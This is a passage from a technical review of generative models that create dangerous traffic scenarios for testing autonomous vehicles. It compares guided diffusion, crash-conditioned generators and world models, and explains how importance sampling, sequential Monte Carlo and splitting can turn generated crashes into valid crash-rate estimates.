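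Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, measured the trade-off between danger and realism in closed-loop simulation. They trained a diffusion model on public recordings from Waymo's cars and guided one agent to pursue the system under test. They ran the same 100 scenarios at three guidance strengths, with three random seeds each. The realism distance in the table measures how far the generated accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) are from recorded ones, so lower is better.

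| Guidance | Collisions with the pursuer | Pursuer leaves the road | Realism distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Strong guidance produced 2.5 times as many collisions as weak guidance, and twice as many pursuers left the road. The realism distance rose by only a quarter, perhaps because it averages over whole drives and the violent part of a drive is short. Phoolari and colleagues changed the weight on pursuit and the size of each guidance step together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

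Realistic collisions are harder to generate when the target vehicle can react. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) reports that causing a collision then often takes harder acceleration, braking or steering than people normally use. The better the driving system, the less realistic the attacking vehicles' behavior therefore probably has to be.

Testers can also combine cost functions or switch between them. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a vehicle too far ahead to be a danger brakes to close the gap, then cuts in once the gap reaches a set distance. *AutoWorld* (2026) steers one vehicle toward the planner's car while discouraging it from leaving the road or hitting other road users. It counts unintended collisions separately, which is sensible because they could otherwise inflate the generator's collision total.

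### The visual generator of July 2026

Li and colleagues' generator takes the image from a background vehicle's front camera and produces that vehicle's throttle, steering and braking, along with its future positions. The images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A selection rule picks the vehicles most likely to cross the tested car's route and gives them routes that pass through the expected point of conflict.

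The collision-seeking cost function is the collision-avoidance cost function with its sign reversed. It applies only when the two cars are already close, and the vehicle drives normally at other times. On ten test routes, this raised collisions per kilometre from 5.68 to 20.77 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving system. Collisions also became more frequent for the three other systems tested, two of which drive from camera images.

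Guidance can also make driving more orderly. Without guidance, background vehicles spent 7.3 percent of the time off the road. A penalty for leaving the drivable area cut this to 3.5 percent, and adding penalties for speed and for coming too close reduced it to 1.3 percent.

The evidence for realism is much weaker. CARLA comes with no recordings of human drivers, so Li and colleagues tested whether speeds and accelerations followed a bell curve, and how far the speeds were from a target distribution. Real traffic may not follow a bell curve, because cars stop at lights, and traffic that follows one can still be full of absurd manoeuvres. The tests covered only the version that avoids collisions. The only evidence that the collision-seeking version behaves realistically is a set of example pictures.

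### Asking for a particular kind of crash

*Conditioning* gives the generator a description of the desired scenario, such as a crash type, a sentence or a path for one vehicle to follow. CrashDiffuser uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to specify which vehicle should hit which, and how. Its diffusion model then generates several candidates and keeps the best. In a test where the target car did not react, generating only one candidate lowered the rate of intended collisions from 64 to 53 percent.

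Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, built CRAG, a system that steers generated scenarios toward a chosen crash type. They trained an autoencoder only on crashes, describing each by seven numbers such as the relative position, heading and speed of the two vehicles. In the autoencoder's latent space, the crashes formed three distinct clusters: left sideswipes, right sideswipes and frontal impacts.

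During a simulation, an ordinary motion predictor drives the traffic until a vehicle comes close to one of these clusters. CRAG then adjusts the predictor's parameters in up to 30 small steps to move the predicted positions toward the centre of the chosen cluster. The comparison method leaves the predictor unchanged and, for each vehicle, selects whichever of its six predicted futures is nearest to the chosen kind of crash. Lu and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times per crash type on a one-way road.

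| Crash type requested | Any collision: comparison | Any collision: CRAG | Requested type: comparison | Requested type: CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| Frontal impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

CRAG controls sideswipes well. When Lu and colleagues steered it toward frontal impacts, total collisions rose but frontal ones fell from 16 to 6 in 1,000 runs. At a simulated intersection, the frontal rate rose from 1.2 to 3.5 percent, but the total collision rate rose to 19.3 percent, so fewer than one crash in five was frontal.

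Lu and colleagues constructed their crash data artificially, despite the paper's title. For the one-way road, they took a vehicle changing lanes in a German highway recording and added a vehicle that had passed at a different time, placing it so that the two collided. For the intersection, they ran a motion predictor until it produced collisions. They report that CRAG's crashes mostly resemble these artificial crashes more closely than the comparison method's do, but this doesn't show that CRAG's crashes resemble real ones.

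### Borrowing from real crashes

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents CrashSim, a system that draws on real crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, the American driving study that also supplied Qian and colleagues' test cases. These are too few to train a generator, so CrashSim looks them up while generating scenarios.

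A vision-language model first examines an ordinary traffic scene and, given national statistics on crash types, picks a vehicle that could plausibly create a hazard. CrashSim then finds a similar event in its library. It copies that event's changes in distance and heading at half-second steps over six seconds and applies them from the chosen vehicle's current position, which gives the diffusion model a rough path to follow. Guidance rewards staying near that path, braking at about the same moment as the real driver did, and colliding. It penalises leaving the road and hitting bystanders.

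Before a real crash, drivers usually notice the danger and brake. Peng and colleagues found that the attackers produced by two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene (which is guided by a language model), mostly kept accelerating. These attackers behave more like people trying to crash than people making mistakes, so a car that handles them may still be poor at predicting a driver who brakes too late.

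CrashSim partly corrects this. Emergency responses take up 32 percent of the process leading to a crash in the real data, 22 percent in CrashSim, and 12 percent in CrashSim without the library. The vision-language model also makes the mix of crash types more realistic. With it, about 9 percent of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real mix, compared with 28 percent without the model.

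Some of this agreement is built into the method, because the guidance rewards matching the timing of a real crash and the vision-language model receives the real crash statistics before choosing. NeuralNDE matched the real mix of crashes for a similar reason. Lane-change crashes are still too common, because the source scenes contain many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes and tested five planners on it. On a scale that combines safety and driving quality, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.08 in ordinary traffic and 0.58 in the new collection, which makes the collection useful for finding weaknesses. But the generator built each crash around the recorded path of the original car, so a planner that drives a little differently may face a different danger or no danger at all.

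### Keeping the crash avoidable

An attacker with no limits can always cause a crash, for example by swerving into the car from half a metre away, but engineers learn very little from such a crash. In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the *largest feasible region* to limit attackers' aggression during training. This region is the set of situations from which at least one way of driving would keep the car safe.

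Chen and colleagues estimate this region using a function h, which is negative when every other vehicle is beyond a set distance and positive when one is closer. For each situation, a neural network estimates the largest value h will reach if the car drives as well as possible from then on. If that value is zero or less, the car can still stay safe. They trained the network on drives by several driving systems because data from only one would show which dangers that system can avoid, rather than which are avoidable at all.

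The attacker then learns by earning rewards for reaching a point of conflict if the car is inside the region and will still be inside it one step later. Otherwise, it earns rewards for making the car safe again. The table shows results at simulated intersections, averaged over ten runs. The infeasible ratio measures how often the car ended up outside the region.

| Attacker | Collision rate | Infeasible ratio |
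|---|---|---|
| KING, an earlier gradient-based method | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a limit | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% |

FREA greatly reduced collisions while still producing many near misses, but the car was outside the region almost as often as with unlimited reinforcement learning. The region's definition helps reconcile these results, because it counts coming too close as a failure even if the cars never touch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the region is unstable because their data was limited, and that their attackers tend to break traffic rules.

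FREA's results also depended less on which system the attackers had trained against. The driving system PlanT crashed in 61 percent of tests with unlimited attackers trained against a different system, and in 45 percent with unlimited attackers trained against PlanT itself. With FREA's attackers, the figures were 10 and 9 percent, respectively.

A crash-rate estimate cannot use this limit as a filter, because some real crashes are unavoidable for the car, such as being hit from behind while boxed in at a red light, and these still count toward its rate. In STRIVE, the second search most often failed to find a way to avoid the crash when the car was hit from behind. Discarding crashes where the search fails makes a test set more useful to engineers improving a planner, but an estimate based on the rest would leave out part of the crash rate.

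### Generating what the sensors see

A world model that generates camera images and lidar readings can also test perception, which most of the tests described so far left out. For example, it can reveal cases where the driving software fails to detect a pedestrian.

Waymo announced such a model on February 6, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and further training taught the adapted model to produce lidar readings that match the images. Waymo (2026) says this lets it simulate things its cars have never encountered, and shows simulations of a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

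Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, which lets them replay a recorded event and ask what would have happened if the car had not yielded. They can rearrange the road layout, the signals and the other road users. They can describe the weather, time of day or a whole scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

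Waymo's announcement describes these controls in some detail but doesn't report how often the driving software detects the same objects in a real scene and in its generated copy, or how probable any generated scene is. It gives no other validation figures. These omissions matter most for the strangest scenes. If the software fails to recognise a generated elephant, the fault could lie with the software or with the generated lidar, and there are few real lidar recordings of elephants on roads to check against. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road, so the ability to generate floods evidently did not ensure that the released software could handle them.

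The Chinese company Baidu, whose robotaxis have driven more than 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel, presented a similar system called Apollo World in November. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Baidu wants it to simulate whole trips, with traffic that responds to the car and obeys the laws of physics.

Gasgoo also reports that Baidu tests each new software version on the road for more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator, and releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the zero-event rule, that record shows with 95 percent confidence that dangerous situations occur fewer than about 7 times per million miles. This is a useful check, but it is far too weak to show that serious crashes are rare. Baidu hopes to move much of the testing into Apollo World, which would make the simulator's accuracy more important.

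### What the measures of realism can detect

The most common measure compares the distributions of quantities such as acceleration in generated and recorded driving. It detects traffic that is generally too jerky or too fast, but two distributions can agree closely while their crash rates differ greatly, as the Hellinger distance example showed.

Phoolari and colleagues' model shows how large that difference can be. Without guidance, it had the best realism distance of the methods they compared (0.46), yet 4.8 percent of its vehicles were in a collision during a simulation of about eight seconds. At 25 miles per hour, that is one crashed vehicle every 1.2 miles, compared with one every 300,000 miles in American police records. Even if nearly all of these collisions were too light for anyone to report, this traffic could not serve as a baseline.

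Physical feasibility checks test whether a real vehicle could follow the path and whether it stays on the road, so they can miss unrealistic driver behavior. For example, a driver who steers smoothly into oncoming traffic passes the first test and, on many roads, the second.

Formal human ratings are rare in this work. Rempe and colleagues balanced STRIVE's penalties by looking at a small number of generated scenarios, and several other papers show selected pictures. A better test would ask people to tell real crashes from generated ones. But it would require real crash data, and most people have seen few crashes from above.

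Tests of whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash depend on how much they assume the driver knows. STRIVE's second search holds the attacker's path fixed and plans around all of it, including moves that haven't happened yet. FREA defines its region by assuming the best possible driving from each moment. A real driver has to notice the danger first, so some crashes that pass either test would be unavoidable for an attentive person.

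### Why a plausible crash carries no frequency

A generator can pass all of these tests and still give no information about how often its crashes happen. For example, CrashSim's comparison with real crash types divides the number of crashes of each type by the total number of crashes, so a city with one crash per million miles and a city with 100 would get the same score if they had the same mix of crash types.

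Engineers need the frequency even when they only want to improve a planner. When Rempe and colleagues retuned their rule-based planner on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenarios, its collision rate in the generated ones fell from 68.6 to 51.4 percent. In ordinary scenarios it rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. The new settings reduce the total number of collisions only if dangerous scenarios make up more than about 7.5 percent of driving. On real roads they are surely much rarer, so the retuned planner would probably crash more often. (Rempe and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the planner a second group of settings for dangerous moments only.)

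Examining an individual scenario more closely doesn't reveal how often it would occur without guidance. In the one-number example, a gap of 1.9 metres can come from any row of the table. A gap that small turns up about once in a billion draws without guidance, and in almost half of draws at a strength of 6. The path is the same in both cases, so even an expert couldn't tell from it which setting was used. To recover the frequency, a tester needs the path's probability both with and without guidance, and a diffusion model doesn't normally output either.

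## Can a steered generative model still yield a valid crash probability?

A steered model can yield a valid crash probability if the tester can compute each scenario's importance weight, but this takes a lot of computation with guided diffusion. A diffusion model builds a path in perhaps 100 random steps. Many sequences of steps can end at the same path, so the path's density is a sum over all of them, and guidance changes every term. Even a correct weight does not remove the baseline error.

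Without weights, the collision rate among guided samples mostly measures the steering. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) also measured the true crash rates in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, which makes this easy to see. Their simulated car crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. The main random input is the error in the car's measurements of that vehicle's position and speed. They first counted crashes in up to 707 million crude Monte Carlo runs per direction, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. They then trained one diffusion model per direction to generate measurement errors that cause crashes.

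| Other vehicle comes from | Crashes per million crude runs | Share of diffusion samples that crash |
|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% |

A crash is about 520 times as likely with a vehicle from the north as with one from the south, but the diffusion model for the south produced crashes 44 times as often as the model for the north did. Ranking the four situations by the collision rate among generated samples would therefore make the safest one look the most dangerous.

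### Models with exact densities

A *normalising flow* is a neural network that turns simple random numbers z into a scenario x through layers that each have an exact inverse. Its density is

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|.

J is the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around z. Designers choose layers that make this determinant quick to compute, but this restricts the network, whose output has exactly as many numbers as its input.

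In *Flow to Rare Events*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) used flows to estimate a crash rate in car-following. They tested a standard car-following formula and capped its braking at 4.5 m/s², because it never crashes without a cap. They fitted a baseline to German highway recordings, then trained flows on the same traffic, giving extra emphasis to situations with a short time to collision. The lead vehicle draws a new acceleration at each of ten steps, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at those steps.

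This method needed 100,000 tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.2, compared with 720,000 for crude Monte Carlo. The two estimates, 148 and 133 crashes per million runs, agree within sampling error. A sevenfold reduction is small, which Ye and colleagues attribute mainly to their simple network. It made crashes common but did not learn the best sampling distribution.

Their weights also rely on an approximation. They computed the probability of each acceleration by dividing the output of one flow by that of another, separately trained flow. These ratios form a proper distribution only if the two networks are consistent with each other. If the ratios at each step summed to 1.02 instead of 1, the estimate after ten steps would be about 18 percent too low. The comparison with crude Monte Carlo rules out a large error of this kind in their test.

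Models that generate one token at a time, as language models do, also give exact probabilities. A traffic model can work this way by choosing each vehicle's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary. The weight is then

w = Π p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the original model and q the steered one. Computing it takes one evaluation of each model per token. The baseline has to be the sampling procedure the simulator really uses. If that procedure discards the least likely tokens, as language models often do, some dangerous movements have a probability of zero and no weight can bring them back.

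Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to text in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They create the sampling distribution by adjusting the language model's parameters, with a penalty that keeps the importance weights from becoming too unequal. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 rare events, some as rare as one in a billion, each with an independently estimated reference probability. A token-based traffic model could use the same method, although a black-box car would provide no gradient to guide the adjustment.

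### Densities from the probability-flow equation

Every diffusion model has a deterministic version that removes noise along a smooth path instead of in random steps. Its *probability-flow equation* gives the velocity v with which a sample moves at each noise level. Following a finished sample x₀ back to pure noise x_T gives its density:

log p(x₀) = log p(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v dt.

The divergence ∇·v measures how fast nearby samples spread apart, which thins out the probability between them.

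Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, used this equation to estimate the probability of tropical cyclones in a diffusion model of the atmosphere. They note that counting guided samples directly "would be wrong". Instead, they weight each guided sample by the ratio of two densities, which they compute by following the sample back to noise once with guidance and once without. They apply guidance only over the narrow range of noise levels at which cyclones form. The weighted estimate had a smaller standard error than simple Monte Carlo.

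The divergence takes the most computation. An eight-second plan for 64 vehicles, with two coordinates ten times a second, has 10,240 numbers, and computing the divergence exactly takes that many derivative calculations at every step. Manshausen and colleagues instead estimate it from three random directions. That estimate is right on average, but the weight is the exponential of the result, and *Flow Perturbation++* (2026) warns that exponentiating generally introduces a bias in high dimensions. If the logarithm of the weight has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the average weight is 1.65 times the correct value, and with a standard deviation of 2 it is 7.4 times the correct value.

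Step size also matters. *FALCON* (2025), which covers similar models used for importance sampling, reports that solvers with fixed steps are good enough to generate samples but systematically overestimate their density. It recommends adaptive steps and an exact divergence. Manshausen and colleagues can't use an adaptive solver because they need the same fixed steps for both calculations. Some of the error presumably cancels in the ratio, but not necessarily all of it.

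### Weights from the denoising steps

A tester who records the random steps can skip both densities. Guidance moves the mean of each step and leaves its spread alone, so the step has a known normal distribution with and without guidance. Let a_k be the guidance shift at step k, measured in standard deviations, and ε_k the random draw at that step. The weight of the whole sequence is

log w = −Σ ( ½|a_k|² + a_k·ε_k ).

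The sampler has already computed both quantities, so the weight costs almost nothing.

In the earlier one-number example, the unguided gap has a mean of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If guidance produces a gap of 1.9 metres at strength 6, the shift is −6 and the random draw is −0.1, so the weight is e^(−18.6), or about 8 in a billion. At strength 4, the same gap has a weight of e^(−16.4), or about 75 in a billion. The weight is larger because weaker guidance produces this gap less often.

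This estimate is unbiased even though each weight is computed for the sequence of steps rather than the finished path, because the average weight of all the sequences that end at a given path equals the density ratio for that path. Individual weights differ from this average, which adds variance. The method also needs random steps, because the unguided version of a deterministic sampler could never have produced the guided sequence, so the ratio doesn't exist.

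The main danger is that small guidance errors compound over many steps. If guidance misses the ideal shift by 0.2 standard deviations at each of 100 steps, the relative variance is about 54, and a 10 percent relative standard error takes about 5,400 runs. A miss of 0.3 raises the number of runs to about 810,000.

### Correcting the samples along the way

*Sequential Monte Carlo* limits this growth by generating many samples side by side and discarding the unpromising ones before they are finished. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, built the *twisted diffusion sampler* on this principle. A score S rates how well the network's prediction of the finished sample meets the target. At each step, the sampler multiplies each sample's weight by

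[S(new sample) / S(old sample)] × [unguided step density / guided step density].

Next it draws a new population from the current one in proportion to the weights, copying heavy samples and dropping light ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges to the correct conditional distribution as it grows, even if S is a poor guess. They used the method for images and protein design, where the goal was the samples themselves.

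The running average of the weights also gives the probability of the target event. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) used this to build an estimator called DireSMC. A crash indicator would not work as the score because it is zero for every safe sample, so it can't guide sampling toward a crash. They instead use a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, then divide by the curve's value at the end and count only samples that cross the threshold. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score, so a bad choice increases only the variance.

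The method was tested on a climate model's diffusion emulator, which generates global monthly maps of temperature, rain, humidity and wind. The target event was a very hot and very dry July in the Pacific Northwest. Each estimate used 1,024 samples and was repeated 16 times.

| Probability from about 10 million crude samples | DireSMC estimate ÷ crude estimate | Relative standard error of one estimate | Speed-up, after extra computing |
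|---|---|---|---|
| 3,140 per million | 0.97 | 7% | 9× |
| 212 per million | 0.99 | 11% | 47× |
| 13.9 per million | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413× |

The precision hardly changes as the event gets rarer. A guided sample took roughly seven or eight times as long as an ordinary one, and the speed-ups account for this. The crude reference for the rarest event is based on about 139 occurrences, so it is uncertain by about 8 percent.

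A regional average temperature is an unusually convenient target because it is a simple function of the generated map with a known gradient. A crash depends on how a black-box car responds, and nobody can compute the gradient of that response. The proof suggests that the tester could instead steer with a surrogate model of the car, then run the real software only on the finished scenarios to see which ones end in a crash. The estimate would stay unbiased, but a short test could miss crashes that cannot happen in the surrogate, like the slow merges described earlier.

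*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Victorino Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) separates the error from using a finite population, which shrinks as the population grows, from errors in the learned network, the step size and the guidance, which remain regardless of population size. Subedi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the target as the probability under the sampler they actually run, so the network's errors become part of the baseline. One of their refinements still breaks the guarantee slightly, because after copying a sample, they alter the copies with a rule that only approximately preserves the right distribution.

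### Splitting without any density

Multilevel splitting estimates a crash probability by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of less rare events. It needs only a way to make varied copies of a promising scenario, not a density from the generator. Hassanaly, Glaws and King (2021) point out in *GANISP* that making these copies is difficult for deterministic systems, because random changes work well for some and fail for others. They trained a second generative model to suggest changes consistent with the system's normal behaviour.

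A diffusion model is easier to handle because all its randomness comes from normally distributed noise. If z is the noise behind a scenario and ξ is a fresh draw, then

z′ = √(1−β²) z + β ξ

has the same normal distribution as z for any β between 0 and 1. This supplies the small changes that splitting needs. A small β keeps most of them acceptable but makes the copies slow to spread out. In the earlier example, splitting took about 275,000 runs, and here each run also requires generating a new scenario. That is affordable for vehicle paths and very expensive for video.

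The tester can also split a drive by saving the simulation's state when a gap becomes small and continuing from it several times with fresh noise. This requires restoring the car's software to the same internal state each time, which a black-box system may not allow. If the software is deterministic, the tester can instead recreate that state by replaying the drive from the start with the same random numbers up to that point.

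*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) applies splitting to two automated vehicles changing lanes, modelled with hand-written rules and no generative model. Splitting gave a collision probability of the order of one in 10 million. Crude Monte Carlo found no collisions, so there was no independent figure to check the estimate against.

### Sampling the model's input noise

The noise offers an even simpler route. A generator with fixed parameters is a function x = G(z), where z holds every random number it uses, including those added at each denoising step. Their joint density φ(z) is a standard normal distribution. The tester can draw z from another distribution q, generate the scenario, run the car and apply the weight

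w(z) = φ(z) / q(z).

There is no determinant or divergence to compute, and the generator can be as much of a black box as the car.

Suppose the car crashes whenever the noise in one particular direction exceeds 4.75. For a standard normal variable the probability is 1.02 in a million, and crude Monte Carlo needs 98 million runs for a 10 percent relative standard error. Now let the tester move the mean in that direction from 0 to b = 4.75. Half of the runs crash, and a draw of t in that direction has the weight e^(−bt + b²/2). Integrating the squared weight over the crash region gives the relative variance per run:

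e^(b²) P(Z > 2b) / p² − 1 ≈ 5.4,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The tester therefore needs about 540 runs, roughly 180,000 times fewer.

Adding a thousand more noise numbers would not change this result, provided the tester does not shift them. But the tester has to know the direction of the shift. The table shows the results of a shift with the right length but the wrong direction.

| Angle between the shift and the true direction | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
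|---|---|
| 0° | 540 |
| 15° | 2,900 |
| 30° | 235,000 |
| 45° | 155 million |

At 45 degrees the method is worse than crude Monte Carlo. An error that large would be careless in two or three dimensions, but it is easy to make in a thousand, because small errors in many coordinates add up. If the tester estimates the direction by averaging the noise behind 100 crashes, each of the other 999 coordinates is off by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Together these errors raise the number of runs needed from 540 to about 14 million. Averaging over 1,000 crashes would lower it to about 1,600, but a tester who already had 1,000 independent crashes in their natural proportions would have little need for the method.

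Scattered failure regions cause a different problem, because a tester may not find them all. Suppose the car crashes when the noise along any one of ten perpendicular directions exceeds 4.75, so the total probability is about ten in a million. A tester who knows all ten directions can sample from an equal mixture of ten shifted distributions and still needs only about 540 runs in total. A tester who has found only one will typically report a tenth of the true rate, like the earlier tester who overlooked Y. Centering a single shifted distribution on the average noise behind all the crashes doesn't help, because that average lies between the regions, where few crashes occur. For two regions in opposite directions, the average is the unshifted baseline.

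How scattered the crashes are in the noise space depends on whether the generator turns similar noise into similar traffic. If it doesn't, a single kind of crash could be split into thousands of small regions. Few papers measure how similar a traffic model's scenes are when the noise is similar.

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, tested noise-space sampling on three simulated systems: a small robot, a racing car drifting round a corner and an F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance. They trained a flow on each simulator's outcomes, then searched the flow's input noise for failures. For the racing car, the best-known variant of the cross-entropy method came within 4 percent of the reference probability when applied in noise space. When applied directly to the outcomes, the same method was close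 on average, but individual estimates varied by 66 percent.

On the F-16, the noise-space estimate was 61.5 percent too low, but it varied by only 0.1 percentage points over 20 trials, so repeating the test would have increased confidence in a wrong estimate. The error could come from a flow that puts too little probability on failures, or from a poor fit of the ellipsoids that Kruse and colleagues used to approximate the failure region. Counting failures in the training data would have been more accurate. With a million simulations and a failure probability of 0.43 percent, the data held about 4,300 failures, enough to estimate the probability to within about 1.5 percent.

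### When new noise enters at every step

This is harder in closed-loop simulation, because the generator keeps drawing new noise as the traffic responds to the car. Phoolari and colleagues' simulator uses a diffusion model to draw an eight-second plan for up to 64 vehicles, runs the first tenth of a second, and then draws a new plan, so an eight-second drive uses 80 plans. The weights remain valid because each ratio is conditioned on everything that has happened so far, but the weight for the whole drive is the product of all 80 ratios.

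If steering gives each plan's ratio a relative variance of 5 percent, the product of the ratios has a relative variance of about 49, and the tester needs about 4,900 runs for a 10 percent relative standard error. For the same standard error, the tester needs about 205,000 runs if the variance per plan is 10 percent, and 216 million if it is 20 percent.

Much of this variance is unnecessary because guidance steers the whole eight-second plan toward a collision and the weight reflects the whole change, but the simulator uses only the first tenth of a second. The model may also sample a plan without a cut-in at the next step, even after the vehicle has started to cut in, so the tester has to steer it repeatedly.

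Replanning once a second would reduce the 80 ratios to eight, but the other drivers would react more slowly, which changes the baseline. NADE's solution, which changes the noise only at a few critical moments, carries over better. With five steered plans at 20 percent each, the steering itself accounts for only about 150 runs. The rest of the variance depends on how much of the danger those five plans control. Resampling whole drives between plans could also help if the tester can copy the state of the car's software.

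### Driving studies that estimate a rate, and those that only find crashes

Few driving studies combine a learned generator with a weighted probability. Ye and colleagues did so for one car following another. In their Interstate 80 tests, O'Kelly and colleagues used an early form of noise-space sampling, altering the random numbers behind their learned drivers. They gained little from it, and the table of angles suggests why.

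Most diffusion work finds failures without estimating their probability. The best-known method is diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. It works in rounds like the cross-entropy method, but with a diffusion model instead of a normal distribution. The model learns to generate disturbances, such as sensor errors, that bring the system to a requested distance from failure. In each round, DiFS requests more dangerous disturbances than in the last, sets a threshold that keeps the worst 30 to 50 percent of the new runs, and retrains the model on every run so far that meets the threshold.

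Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, including an intersection with 96 random numbers and an F-16 with 1,200. On a simulated lunar lander with 400 random numbers, two-thirds of the final samples were failures, after a budget of 100,000 simulations. The lander's true failure probability is 0.56 in a million. That figure comes from two billion crude Monte Carlo runs made without DiFS, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

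To turn these failures into a rate, the tester needs the density of the sampler as well as the baseline density f. Here f is known, since the disturbances are normally distributed, and recorded denoising steps could supply the rest. Let x₀ be the finished disturbance and x₁ to x_K the noisier versions behind it, and write F for the process that adds noise in training and Q for the learned process that removes it. Then

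w = f(x₀) Π F(x_k | x_{k−1}) / [ Q(x_K) Π Q(x_{k−1} | x_k) ]

is a valid weight, provided every denoising step adds some noise. Delecki and colleagues mention the potential to compute likelihoods as one attraction of diffusion models, but they don't report a weighted estimate. With 1,200 numbers and many steps, the weights might well be too unequal to use.

Incomplete coverage would also limit such an estimate. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), Wang and colleagues extended DiFS to varying starting positions and measured the share of real failures that had a generated failure close by. It was 80 percent for vehicles from the south and 43 percent for those from the west. If more than half of the real failures are rarely sampled, the estimate would probably be too low. A single model trained on all four directions missed failures involving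 vehicles from some of them, so they trained a separate model for each direction.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied DiFS to the planner of a commercial truck, with errors in the perceived position of a vehicle during a cut-in. DiFS produced nine collisions in 300 runs, while crude Monte Carlo produced none in 2,000. By the zero-event rule, the collision probability under crude Monte Carlo is below 1.5 in 1,000, so DiFS made collisions at least 20 times as common. Despite its title, the paper doesn't compute a weighted crash rate. Its error distribution describes the largest errors that a sensor specification would allow, so a weighted rate would be closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

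Nobody appears to have published a weighted crash probability from a guided diffusion model of closed-loop traffic, or from a full-scale video world model. The climate results show that a large output does not by itself prevent such an estimate. But a driving video model would add a black-box car, fresh noise at every step and far more random inputs than the examples above, and each run would take a lot of compute.

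It would also need an automatic way to decide whether a generated video contains a crash. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who tested Vista and GEM judged the clips by eye, which is impossible for a million drives. If a detector wrongly reports a crash in one of every 10,000 safe videos, and real crashes occur in one of every million videos, false alarms outnumber crashes by about 100 to one. Importance weights would not reduce this error, because they would recover the rate at which the detector reports crashes, including false alarms.

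## What have these estimates shown in practice, and who relies on them?

NADE's developers have used it to assess a complete driving system, Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source software from the 2023 track tests. In 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated that it would have 3.01 crashes per thousand miles in simulated Mcity traffic, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. It also passed only 6 of 14 set scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but the abstract and the table of results give six.)

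To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues had the software drive laps of a route with traffic lights at intersections, roundabouts and a stretch of main road. Each lap had new random traffic and ended when the car crashed or completed the route. They ran about 3,500 laps over 936 hours on rented cloud servers.

To make crashes common, the researchers multiplied the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000. They capped the result at 0.1 for intersections and 0.01 elsewhere to balance the crash types. If a driver at an intersection has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a collision, the test raises it to 3 percent, and a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. At a roundabout, the cap limits the raised chance to 1 percent, and the crash counts as 1/1,000. This procedure gives valid probabilities, unlike the printed formula with a factor of 3,000 criticised earlier,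 so it is probably closer to what the researchers ran.

### What the Autoware crash rate proves

Autoware crashed so often that the test didn't need importance sampling. Estimating the crash rate with a relative half-width of 30 percent at 90 percent confidence takes about 30 crashes. At 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, crude Monte Carlo, which simulates ordinary traffic, would produce that many in about 10,000 miles, or a little over 900 hours at an average of 11 mph. If the simulator ran at roughly real-time speed, crude Monte Carlo could have reached that precision in about the time the weighted test took.

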